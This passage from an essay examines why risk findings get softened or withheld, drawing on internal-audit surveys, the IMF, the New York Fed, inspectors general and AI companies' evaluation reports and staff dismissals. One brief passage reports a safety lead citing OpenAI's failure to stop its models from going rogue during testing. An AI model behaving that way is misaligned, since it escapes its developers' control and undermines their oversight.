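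An independent check of the underlying work is better evidence than a count of deletions. A Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2015) describes a dispute in the Pentagon inspector general's office, which had issued a "clean" audit opinion, meaning that the accounts were reliable. Its own audit team had concluded that it lacked the evidence to give any opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer. The inspector general asked the office's audit quality reviewer to look again. The reviewer supported the team, blamed impaired independence and recommended reissuing the report with the disclaimer. The speech was hostile to the office, but the reviewer's conclusion carries more weight because he worked there.

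### What chief auditors report

For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed chief audit executives in North America, interviewed heads of audit and ran focus groups. Journal of Accountancy's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) puts the number surveyed at 494, and slides by Miller put the number of interviews at 23. The slides define political pressure as leaders using their authority to manipulate audits, for personal benefit or to protect the organisation.

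*Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) reports that nearly 55% of the chief auditors surveyed said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. About 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and nearly 32% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

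The 49% of auditors told to stay out of an area matter as much as the 55% told to soften a finding, because an auditor who stays out of an area has no finding to soften. Both figures count instructions, not how often auditors obeyed them, and a single instruction in a long career is enough to be counted. An executive who asks for a change may also be right about the facts. Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, would not call the practice commonplace, but said it was "not that uncommon, either".

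A larger, worldwide survey the same year produced a lower figure. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that it reached 14,518 internal auditors. According to the magazine *CFO*, 23% of them said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed was valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. If everyone who declined had faced such pressure, the total would be 34%. Only about a quarter of the respondents were chief auditors, and junior staff may seldom deal with the executives who make these demands.

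Barclay Simpson's *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a recruitment firm's summary of the global survey, reports that chief auditors most often named the chief executive as the source of pressure (38%), while 44% of ordinary audit staff named their own department. Much of the softening may therefore happen before a report leaves the risk unit. Leadership might then sincerely deny having interfered, because it never asked anyone to change the report. The edits at USAID also took place inside the watchdog's office.

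In two of Miller's cases, even a faithful report would have done little good. In one, a chief executive refused to meet the chief auditor, on a lawyer's advice, to avoid having direct knowledge of a problem. In the other, an executive swayed the conclusion by giving the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could present the results.

### Optimism in software status reports

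Studies of software projects give a rough measure of how often people slant their reports. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied project managers in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. A later article by Keil and other colleagues, reposted by Shyam (2014), describes a review of the records of 56 experienced managers. The managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse.

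An executive can't correct this bias by discounting every report. Suppose the ratio of rosy to gloomy reports is exactly two to one and every biased report is off by one point on a ten-point scale. Out of 100 reports, 40 are a point too rosy, 20 are a point too gloomy and 40 are right. Marking every report down by a point would correct the 40 rosy ones and make the other 60 less accurate. The executive needs to know which reports are biased and can't tell from the reports alone.

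The sample of 56 managers is small, and whether a report counts as "biased" depends on someone's view of the project's true state. The managers were also reporting on their own work, so bad news reflected on them. Evaluators who find a dangerous ability in a model usually did not build it, so they have less to be embarrassed about. The figures probably apply better to a launch team describing its own safeguards than to these evaluators.

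Other research on software projects links the optimism to rank. Carrier Management (2014), summarising 14 studies by Keil and others over 15 years, reports that many employees put a positive spin on what they tell senior managers, mainly because those managers have more power than they do. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 people who had worked on computer systems in government agencies, found more reporting bias in projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. A flagship AI launch is large and important, so strong controls on its reporting matter more than they would for a minor update.

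A warning can also reach one group of readers while another group is reassured. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, failed when it launched in October 2013. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in late March, and some senior White House officials were briefed on its report in April, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*. Some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track.

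### Research on sensitive subjects at Google and Meta

Technology companies have edited research for reasons closer to those an AI evaluator might face. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", such as face analysis and sorting people by race, gender or politics. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing them. Reuters found that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

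Reuters compared a draft with the published version of a paper on content recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In the draft, they warned that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed all references to Google's products.

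In a related dispute that month, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave a reason for stricter review. He complained that a paper co-written by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. That could be a fair criticism, and a paragraph about the remedies would have answered it. Replacing a list of harms with a list of benefits goes well beyond adding such a paragraph. But the Reuters account covers only a few papers, all meant for publication, and describes Google as it was in 2020.

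In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's studies of children in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked the research. The documents included advice on handling sensitive subjects after a leak in 2021. One suggestion was to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would keep the communications confidential. Another was to write findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

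Meta replied that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Those approvals would rebut a charge that Meta stopped doing such research, but a company can approve many studies and still edit how researchers describe the results.

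The following month a District of Columbia Superior Court judge ruled that Meta could not use lawyer–client confidentiality to withhold a separate set of communications in the District's lawsuit over harm to young users. The judge found evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit parts of their findings on teenagers to reduce Meta's legal liability. Meta disagreed, called the communications routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings.

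The ruling was about access to evidence and did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. The court's finding and Meta's denial can both be true, since researchers can keep all their data and still leave a result out of a presentation. Checking whether the files still exist would not reveal that a result had been omitted or moved.

### Why system cards invite guarded wording

AI companies write for even more readers. Customers use a system card to decide whether to buy access to a model, and regulators can check it against the company's commitments. A lawyer suing the company can quote it in court, and someone planning an attack can search it for weak points. The company's leaders and staff read it too. A sentence that would help an executive, such as "we do not know whether the safeguards will hold", may alarm customers and help a plaintiff.

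California's frontier AI law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which deters them from flatly claiming that a model is safe, while the threat of lawsuits deters them from flatly admitting that it is dangerous. A careful writer will therefore end up with sentences such as "our evaluations did not provide evidence that the model enables this harm", which is accurate whether the tests were thorough or weak.

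OpenAI's Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group separately from the public system card, so it can be blunter. But if the same people prepare both in the same few weeks, they may save time by writing the internal report in sentences they could later publish. They may also word it cautiously because they worry that a court will order the company to hand it over. A company could reduce the first problem by finalizing the internal report before anyone starts on the public one, which would also give it two versions to compare.

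Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published reports showing strong model scores on biology and hacking tests, then concluded that the models were not dangerous enough to need more safeguards. He said the companies usually did not explain why those scores implied safety or what score would have changed their minds, and that their tests did not draw out everything the models could do.

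This is a serious criticism of the reports as arguments, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed a finding. A company may have sound reasons that it keeps private, especially in biology, where a full explanation could help an attacker. Or it may have reached its conclusion by loose judgement, in which case the internal report has the same gap. The criticism also dates from mid-2025, and OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold shows that a company can publish an unwelcome conclusion plainly, at least when it believes its safeguards are ready.

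### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had an unusually close view of how the company words its safety reports. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

Robinson argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but that this no longer works as models become more capable, and he pointed to its failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the pace of work "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin,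 *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

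Robinson complains about haste and culture, and Simon (2026) introduced his NPR interview with him, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, in the same terms. In the published accounts of his essay, Robinson does not accuse anyone of removing or softening a finding. Haste could still affect the wording, since a team with two days to finish a report has little time to argue over a sentence or restore a missing comparison. That is an inference from how people work under deadlines, and Robinson's resignation does not confirm it.

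### Framing that gets a finding heard

Rittenberg and Miller documented a lot of pressure, but they still advised auditors to present their findings as business risks. They believe the most effective chief auditors can explain a finding from management's perspective instead of internal audit's narrower one. Executives may ignore a blunt finding because they can't see what to do about it, and good framing can make that clear without hiding anything.

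In the biology example, the evaluators could write: "Three of ten testers got past the safeguards within an hour. Without safeguards, the model raises a novice's success rate from 30% to 60%. A stronger filter would take two weeks. Until it is ready, we recommend releasing the model only to vetted customers." This version keeps every important number from the first draft, so it is no softer, and it is probably more useful because it gives leadership a choice it can make that afternoon.

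This kind of framing can also help a unit keep a finding in its report. At a large American retailer, the director of information technology wanted the chief auditor to delete key findings about serious technical weaknesses before releasing a report. The auditor reported them anyway and said the quality of the audit work helped settle the dispute, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Other auditors resolved similar demands by talking to the executive who made them.

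The same advice can become an excuse for softening a report. Rittenberg cites Miryam Pena, an ethics and compliance officer, who warned that auditors under pressure may "smooth the findings" to be accepted as team players. An evaluator who thinks about what leadership can act on may also drop the option leadership would dislike most, as the adviser does in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model of pandering. In the biology example, that option might be to cancel the launch.

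Companies could distinguish helpful framing from protective framing if they kept every draft and recorded who made each change and why. Reviewers could then check whether editors tone down reassuring results as readily as alarming ones, and whether softer wording tends to appear after someone responsible for the launch has read the draft. Comparing how often leadership acts on blunt reports and on carefully framed ones would be less reliable, because staff may most carefully frame the findings that leadership is least likely to accept.

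An experiment would avoid that problem. A company could take an old report, give the first draft to some executives and the final version to others, and ask each group how likely it is that the model is dangerous. Independent experts would answer the same question after studying the raw results. Suppose the experts say 40%, and executives who read the first draft say 60%. If those who read the final version say 45%, the editing corrected the report. If they say 15%, the editing favored the launch by understating the danger, even if every sentence in the final version was true.

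## When staff do not raise a concern

Some concerns never reach a draft. Researchers call speaking up "voice" and holding back "silence", and they mostly have to study silence by asking people what they once kept to themselves. According to *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, the established approaches assume that people consider how risky it is to speak and whether it would do any good. An evaluator may keep quiet because she fears for her next promotion, or because she expects leadership to launch the model whatever she says.

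Escalation-only authority mostly affects the second reason, the belief that speaking up won't change anything, because it lets leadership refuse advice. The power to punish an adviser comes instead from managers' control over the pay and promotion of almost everyone who works for them, including staff whose unit can stop a launch.

In the earlier rule for flagging, fear raises *c*, what an evaluator loses by speaking, and a sense of futility lowers *a*, the chance that leadership acts. The table shows how sure an evaluator must be that a finding is real before flagging it, with *H* set to 100 and *L* to zero.

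| | Leadership acts on 90% of flags | Leadership acts on 20% of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking costs 5 | 5.6% | 25% |
| Speaking costs 10 | 11.1% | 50% |

The effects of the two reasons multiply. Suppose a company starts in the bottom right corner. If it protects evaluators from retaliation and so halves what they stand to lose by speaking up, the threshold for speaking up drops from 50% to 25%. If its leaders instead start acting on most flags, the threshold drops to about 11%. Protection would matter more if the threat to people's careers were greater, but a company can't convince staff that leaders will act on a warning just by banning retaliation.

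### What people say they held back

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising. Thirty-four recalled keeping an important concern from their superiors because they felt unable to raise it, and only about half usually felt comfortable speaking up. They most often withheld concerns about a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance, which 15 of them mentioned.

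The 34 staff who had not raised a concern most often said they feared being labelled negatively and damaging relationships they valued. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. The sample is small, and the 34 include anyone who had kept quiet even once in their career.

Fear therefore ranked above futility among these employees, but few of them were employed to find problems. Risk unit staff are, so they should be less afraid of looking negative, though no more confident that leadership will listen. This is an inference, and it may not hold for the subject that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees avoided most. An evaluator who readily reports that a model is dangerous may still hesitate to report that a colleague tested it badly.

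Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied how feeling less powerful than others at work affects speaking up, which is closer to the situation of a unit with escalation-only authority. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes their laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. People who felt less powerful kept more to themselves. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that this effect was much weaker when people thought their supervisor was open to input. Leaders who visibly listen might therefore offset some of what a risk unit loses by lacking stop authority, although the studies were about how powerful people felt, not what their unit had the right to decide.

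People do not always weigh risks and benefits before keeping quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies for *Implicit Voice Theories*, starting with interviews at a large corporation and then using surveys. They found five unspoken rules that helped to explain silence. The right-hand column of the table applies each rule to an AI company.

| Unspoken rule | What an evaluator might hold back |
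|---|---|
| The boss will take criticism of current practice personally | Doubts about a set of tests that the head of evaluations designed |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | A strange result from a single run |
| Don't go over the boss's head | A concern that a manager has already turned down |
| Don't embarrass the boss in front of others | A correction to a slide during a launch meeting |
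| Speaking up damages careers | A finding that would delay a launch |

The rule about solid data does the most harm in risk work. It is good advice for someone proposing a new expense system, but a strange result from a single run should prompt more testing even though it isn't solid data. People who follow such rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A staff survey with questions only about fear would miss these people.

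A more recent meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), suggests that voice and silence are largely separate, so the same person can speak up often and also withhold a lot. How much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought it had an impact, and how much they withheld depended more on whether they felt safe. If that holds for risk units, escalation-only authority would mainly reduce the number of concerns staff volunteer, while punishment would mainly increase what they conceal.

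### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the economies of its member countries and warns them of dangers. Its economists' warnings can be rejected first by IMF management and then by the governments that receive them. The IMF gave few clear warnings in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of management, investigated why in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011).

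In April 2007, the IMF's main forecast was still that world growth would stay strong, and it judged that risks had declined since the previous September. Another IMF publication had described many of the dangers that later materialised, but in general terms, without estimating their size, and alongside a reassuring overall outlook.

The office reviewed internal documents and interviewed staff, managers and government officials. Many staff worried about the consequences of contradicting their supervisors, management or national authorities. Several senior people thought that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Staff also expected management to side with the government in a dispute, so disagreeing seemed pointless.

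Governments rarely had to apply pressure to get this result. IMF staff and managers who dealt with the United States reported no overt pressure to change their messages, although some other large economies pushed for softer language. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that political constraints were not a major factor, "with the possible exception of self-censorship". Governments had occasionally asked the IMF to replace members of the teams that assessed them, and staff throughout the organisation knew about it.

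IMF teams felt freer to give blunt analysis to smaller and poorer countries than to the largest ones. Self-censorship could explain the difference, since the largest countries had more power over the IMF. But the teams may also have been more candid with smaller and poorer countries because they were more confident in their analysis. The dangers there were often traditional ones, such as unsustainable borrowing, which IMF economists understood better than mortgage-backed securities.

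An IMF department whose countries were among the worst affected surveyed its own staff in October 2009. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* reports that just under half of the department's economists felt their ideas were considered and listened to. Fewer than a third thought other departments listened to its comments on their work, and almost half blamed poor incentives, such as the lack of credit for a good comment. The comments also tended to arrive late, after a document's writers had settled on their views.

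Some people did raise concerns. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned at a conference in Jackson Hole that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and set off a full-blown crisis. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its work programme or its main publications. At the IMF, most staff reviewers doubted a 2006 claim that financial innovation was making the banking system more resilient. An economist who saw the IMF disregard its chief economist's warning had good reason to expect no better response to their own.

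The IMF (2011) published its staff's objections together with the evaluation. Staff argued that they had considered contrarian views but misjudged them, as had most financial experts elsewhere. They thought the evaluation office had dismissed gaps in the data too easily and that "groupthink" was "as much a description as an explanation". They also warned that raising more alarms would produce more false ones.

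The first objection is the hardest to answer, because an economist who believed the banks were sound had no concern to withhold. The office gave groupthink a large role and described its weighting of the causes as subjective. Its interviews also took place after the crash, when it was more comfortable to remember keeping quiet than to remember missing the danger. The evaluation is good evidence that staff expected to be punished for dissent and that written dissent had no effect, but it can't show how many economists saw the danger and said nothing.

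### Examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and has considerable power over them, but its examiners must first get their findings past their own managers. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Beim got unlimited access and the help of eight senior staff on the understanding that the results would stay secret, and he interviewed dozens of employees.

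Beim's report described examiners who feared making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Managers wanted consensus, and layers of review weakened the examiners' findings. Some staff thought that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in", one of them told Beim, meaning that the banks had won over the people who were supposed to police them. Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

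He also found the second reason for silence. Officials had noticed risk building up before the crisis and had given long presentations on it, but no meeting ended with a decision to act. After a few such meetings, examiners may stop preparing presentations even if they are not afraid of anyone.

Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view and adding "willingness to contradict me" to annual staff evaluations. He gave Dudley a draft, Dudley thanked him, and Beim heard nothing more. The report became public only in 2011, when the commission Congress had set up to investigate the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

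The promise of secrecy probably led staff to speak more openly than they would have in a public inquiry, but it also kept outsiders from testing the conclusions while they were fresh. Beim could report what examiners told him about the culture, but he had no count of withheld findings and could not show that a bolder examiner would have changed the outcome for any particular bank.

Recordings from a few years later add evidence that does not depend on memory. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of a new group of expert examiners and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. In one 40-minute meeting, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change her conclusion that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra offered to submit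 the finding and be overruled, but that did not satisfy her boss.

Her offer would have led to an override, with both the finding and its rejection on file. If she had changed her conclusion first, there would have been nothing to override. A manager who dislikes refusing advice can therefore prefer that the adviser never give it, perhaps most strongly where the organisation keeps careful records of refusals.

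The New York Fed says it fired Segarra only for her performance and that staff have several ways to raise concerns. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits, because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under. Her recordings cover one team and an examiner who did speak up, so they are better evidence of how managers responded to a blunt finding than of how often her colleagues withheld one.

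### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and described the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had previously been normal.

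OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It added that each of them had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

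The three give different accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the organisation investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

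It is undisputed that OpenAI dismissed all three, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company has not disclosed exactly what any of the three did. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a clear rule or punished people for being difficult.

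The claim that colleagues are afraid comes from people who had just lost their jobs and no longer worked with them, and nobody has published a survey to test it. The claim is still plausible, and it could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Staff who don't know exactly what was forbidden will probably also avoid things that were allowed. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office likewise said that failing to explain why a team member was replaced could discourage others from disagreeing, even when the reason was valid.

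An employer may have good legal and personal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but it can still publish the rule. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until OpenAI does so, an evaluator might feel safe telling the head of safety about a bad result but not discussing it with METR. That would affect internal reports too, because talking to outside specialists can help an evaluator find out whether a strange result matters.

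In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former employees from the terms. Those agreements restricted people who had left, so they are weak evidence of what current staff report to their managers.

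### Open dissent in 2026

There is considerable evidence that staff at AI companies do speak up. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced models. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. They also wrote that, before OpenAI dismissed them, its staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Their account is strong evidence against a general culture of silence, because they had good reason to criticise the company.

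Others have left and explained why in public. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI over the pace of its work, and Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September over safety. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

That same month, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer thought the two companies' strongest models could be safely released. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees considered the problem fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives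 had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Mills's sources described debates, which is evidence that people inside the companies voiced these disagreements openly. Her report also hints at a sense of futility. People who think executives are out of touch have less reason to bring them another finding, though they may equally decide to press it more forcefully. We can't tell from her sources how common either response is. They may have stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals, or simply because of the confidentiality agreements that most technology workers sign.

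### Why dissent and silence can coexist

At the IMF, some reviewers objected in writing to optimistic conclusions during the same years that other economists, as they said in interviews, toned down what they told governments. The written objections alone would have suggested that the institution tolerated dissent well, while the interviews alone would have suggested that nobody dared to disagree.

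An employee can sign *Pacing the Frontier* and still say nothing about a problem with a specific test, partly because some concerns are harder to raise than others. Each person who signed the letter took a position on the whole industry, along with more than a thousand others, and did not have to accuse anyone in particular. By September some executives were also calling for a slowdown. An evaluator who suspects that the biology test for next week's launch was too easy would have to say so alone, with uncertain evidence, and challenge a colleague's work and a manager's deadline. Doing so would break several of the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson describe, and would touch on the subject that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees withheld most often.

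Resignations are similarly ambiguous. Someone who resigns no longer needs the company's approval, so a frank essay afterwards is weak evidence that they felt free to be frank before. Resignations can also leave a unit less outspoken. If 20 of a unit's 100 staff readily raise awkward findings and half of those 20 resign in protest, outsiders hear ten objections, but the share of outspoken people in the unit falls from 20% to about 11%.

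The open letter came out in July, before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so its signatures can't show whether staff still felt as free to speak out in November. The Axios report came afterwards, but it relied on anonymous sources. A second open letter with as many OpenAI signatures would be better evidence that the dismissals had not frightened staff.

Even that would not reveal whether evaluators were holding back particular results. Soon after each release, a company could ask them anonymously to describe any result they considered reporting but didn't, and to explain why. It would learn more from the reasons than from the number of replies. Evaluators who feared that reporting would hurt them need better protection, those who expected nobody to act need leaders who respond to the findings they receive, and those who had only one run need more time to test.

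## Reporting to a second body

A second reporting line lets a risk unit report formally to a body other than its executives, such as a board committee or a legislature. An evaluator who expects her managers to ignore a finding might speak up if someone else would also read it. The second line also makes findings harder to suppress, which should encourage frank reports. But the unit would be telling outsiders about a fault in work its own managers are responsible for, and it would have to keep working for those managers afterwards.

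### An experiment with internal auditors

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, had 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud. They varied how high the risk was, and had some auditors report to management and others to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and auditors. Those who reported to the audit committee gave lower assessments.

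Auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the audit committee than to management, and the researchers attribute their lower risk assessments to this. Going to the committee is probably more threatening because a manager who hears of a problem first can fix it quietly. An auditor who goes to the committee has reported the manager to people who could fire the manager, and they may demand proof the auditor doesn't yet have.

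Under the earlier flagging rule, the board may be more likely to act than management (a higher *a*), but going to the board may also cost the auditor more (a higher *c*). Suppose *H* is 100 and *L* is zero. If management acts on 20% of flags and flagging costs 5, the auditor flags anything with more than a 25% chance of being real. If the board acts on 50% of flags but going to it costs 20, her threshold rises to 40%, so she flags less to the board than she would to management, even though the board is more likely to act. If the company could keep her cost of going to the board at 5, the threshold would fall to 10%.

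The lower assessments given to the committee may have been the auditors' real view, and the higher ones an exaggeration to get management to act. The threats the auditors perceived are evidence against this explanation, but the experiment can't rule it out. The experiment also compared reports to management with reports to the committee, whereas a second reporting line usually means that both get the same report. An auditor who knows that management will see whatever she tells the board may behave differently than she would when reporting to either one alone.

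Norman and colleagues also tested whether breaking the assessment into parts and judging each separately would help. This did not affect internal auditors as it does external ones, or bring the expected benefits. A more structured form may therefore do little for an evaluator who worries about who will read it.

### How inspectors general report

The United States government has the most developed second reporting line. Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 after finding widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit at the federal health department. A Senate committee argued that auditors have a conflict of interest if they work for the person whose programmes they audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, and agency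 heads appoint the rest.

An inspector general can open an audit or investigation without permission, see the agency's records directly, subpoena documents from outsiders and hire staff. The agency's head can stop the work only in limited circumstances, such as to protect national security. But an inspector general can't order the agency to act on the findings.

Most inspectors general must post a report online within three days of giving the final version to the agency's head. The agency must then issue a formal decision on each audit finding. Twice a year, the inspector general also summarises the office's work for the agency's head, who has 30 days to send the summary to Congress. The head can add comments but can't change the text.

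At an AI company, a finding may be cut to one line on a launch-readiness slide before it reaches decision-makers. The Act prevents agency managers from shortening an inspector general's finished report this way, but it can't prevent the inspector general's own office from softening the draft, as happened with the aid agency's audits.

The Act also tries to stop agencies from underfunding their inspectors general. The president's budget must show how much each inspector general originally requested, and include a comment if the proposed amount would substantially hinder the work. But GAO's *Inspectors General* (2011) found separate amounts in that year's budget for only 7 of the 33 inspectors general appointed by agency heads. Four others were too new to be included, and the budget left out the remaining 22.

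### The seven-day letter

The Act has a faster procedure for emergencies. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must immediately report it to the agency's head, who must forward the report to Congress within seven days.

Inspectors general rarely send seven-day letters. Of the 62 that GAO surveyed, only one had sent one in fiscal years 2008 to 2010. GAO had earlier found that nobody sent one between January 1990 and April 1998. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress in 2012 that the office had sent none since January 2009, but knew of no serious problem that Congress had not heard about in some other way (DOT OIG 2012).

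GAO explains that agencies usually fix the problem before the letter becomes necessary. If so, the letter works as a threat. Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, accepted that inspectors general used it as leverage but objected that Congress then never learned of the problem, according to Federal News Network. GAO and Issa could both be right. An agency may fix a problem to avoid a letter, and the legislators who are supposed to watch for a pattern of such problems then won't learn of it.

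The one letter GAO found dates from May 2009, when an inspector general objected to a settlement between an agency and one of its grantees. The details match the case of Gerald Walpin, inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, whom President Obama removed that June. The White House said it removed him for his conduct, not for the letter. Even so, other inspectors general would have noticed that he lost his job within weeks of sending it.

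An emergency procedure also forces the person using it to make an accusation. A routine report can contain the same facts without implying that the agency's head has failed. If Norman and colleagues are right about personal threat, a risk unit would be more candid in a report that always goes to the board than in one it has to choose to send through a special channel.

### Recommendations that agencies leave open

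Most inspectors general must list the recommendations their agencies have not carried out and the money that carrying them out might save. Anyone can search for open recommendations on a shared website, oversight.gov. This gives agencies some reason to act, because a refusal stays visible long after news coverage ends.

The number of open recommendations can be a misleading measure of how responsive an agency is. Suppose an inspector general's office makes 100 recommendations a year, and its agency accepts all of them but takes two years to carry each one out. About 200 will be open at any time. Another office makes 20 a year, all easy ones, and its agency finishes each in six months, leaving about 10 open. The second agency looks far more responsive, but its inspector general may have stopped asking for anything difficult. It would help to know how old each recommendation is and whether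 the agency agreed with it.

Estimates of savings have a similar weakness. Inspectors general reported $43.3 billion in potential savings from their work in fiscal year 2009, about $18 for every dollar of their budgets. But these savings depend on agencies following recommendations that they are free to reject.

The website, Oversight.gov, belongs to the inspectors general's joint council. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release the council's funds, and Oversight.gov and several inspectors general's own sites went offline until the council received the money in November. The inspectors general still had a duty to publish, but many of their reports were not widely available for more than a month.

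### Acting inspectors general

When an inspector general leaves, an acting inspector general fills in until a successor arrives, sometimes for years. One who wants the permanent job has a reason to please the people who influence the appointment.

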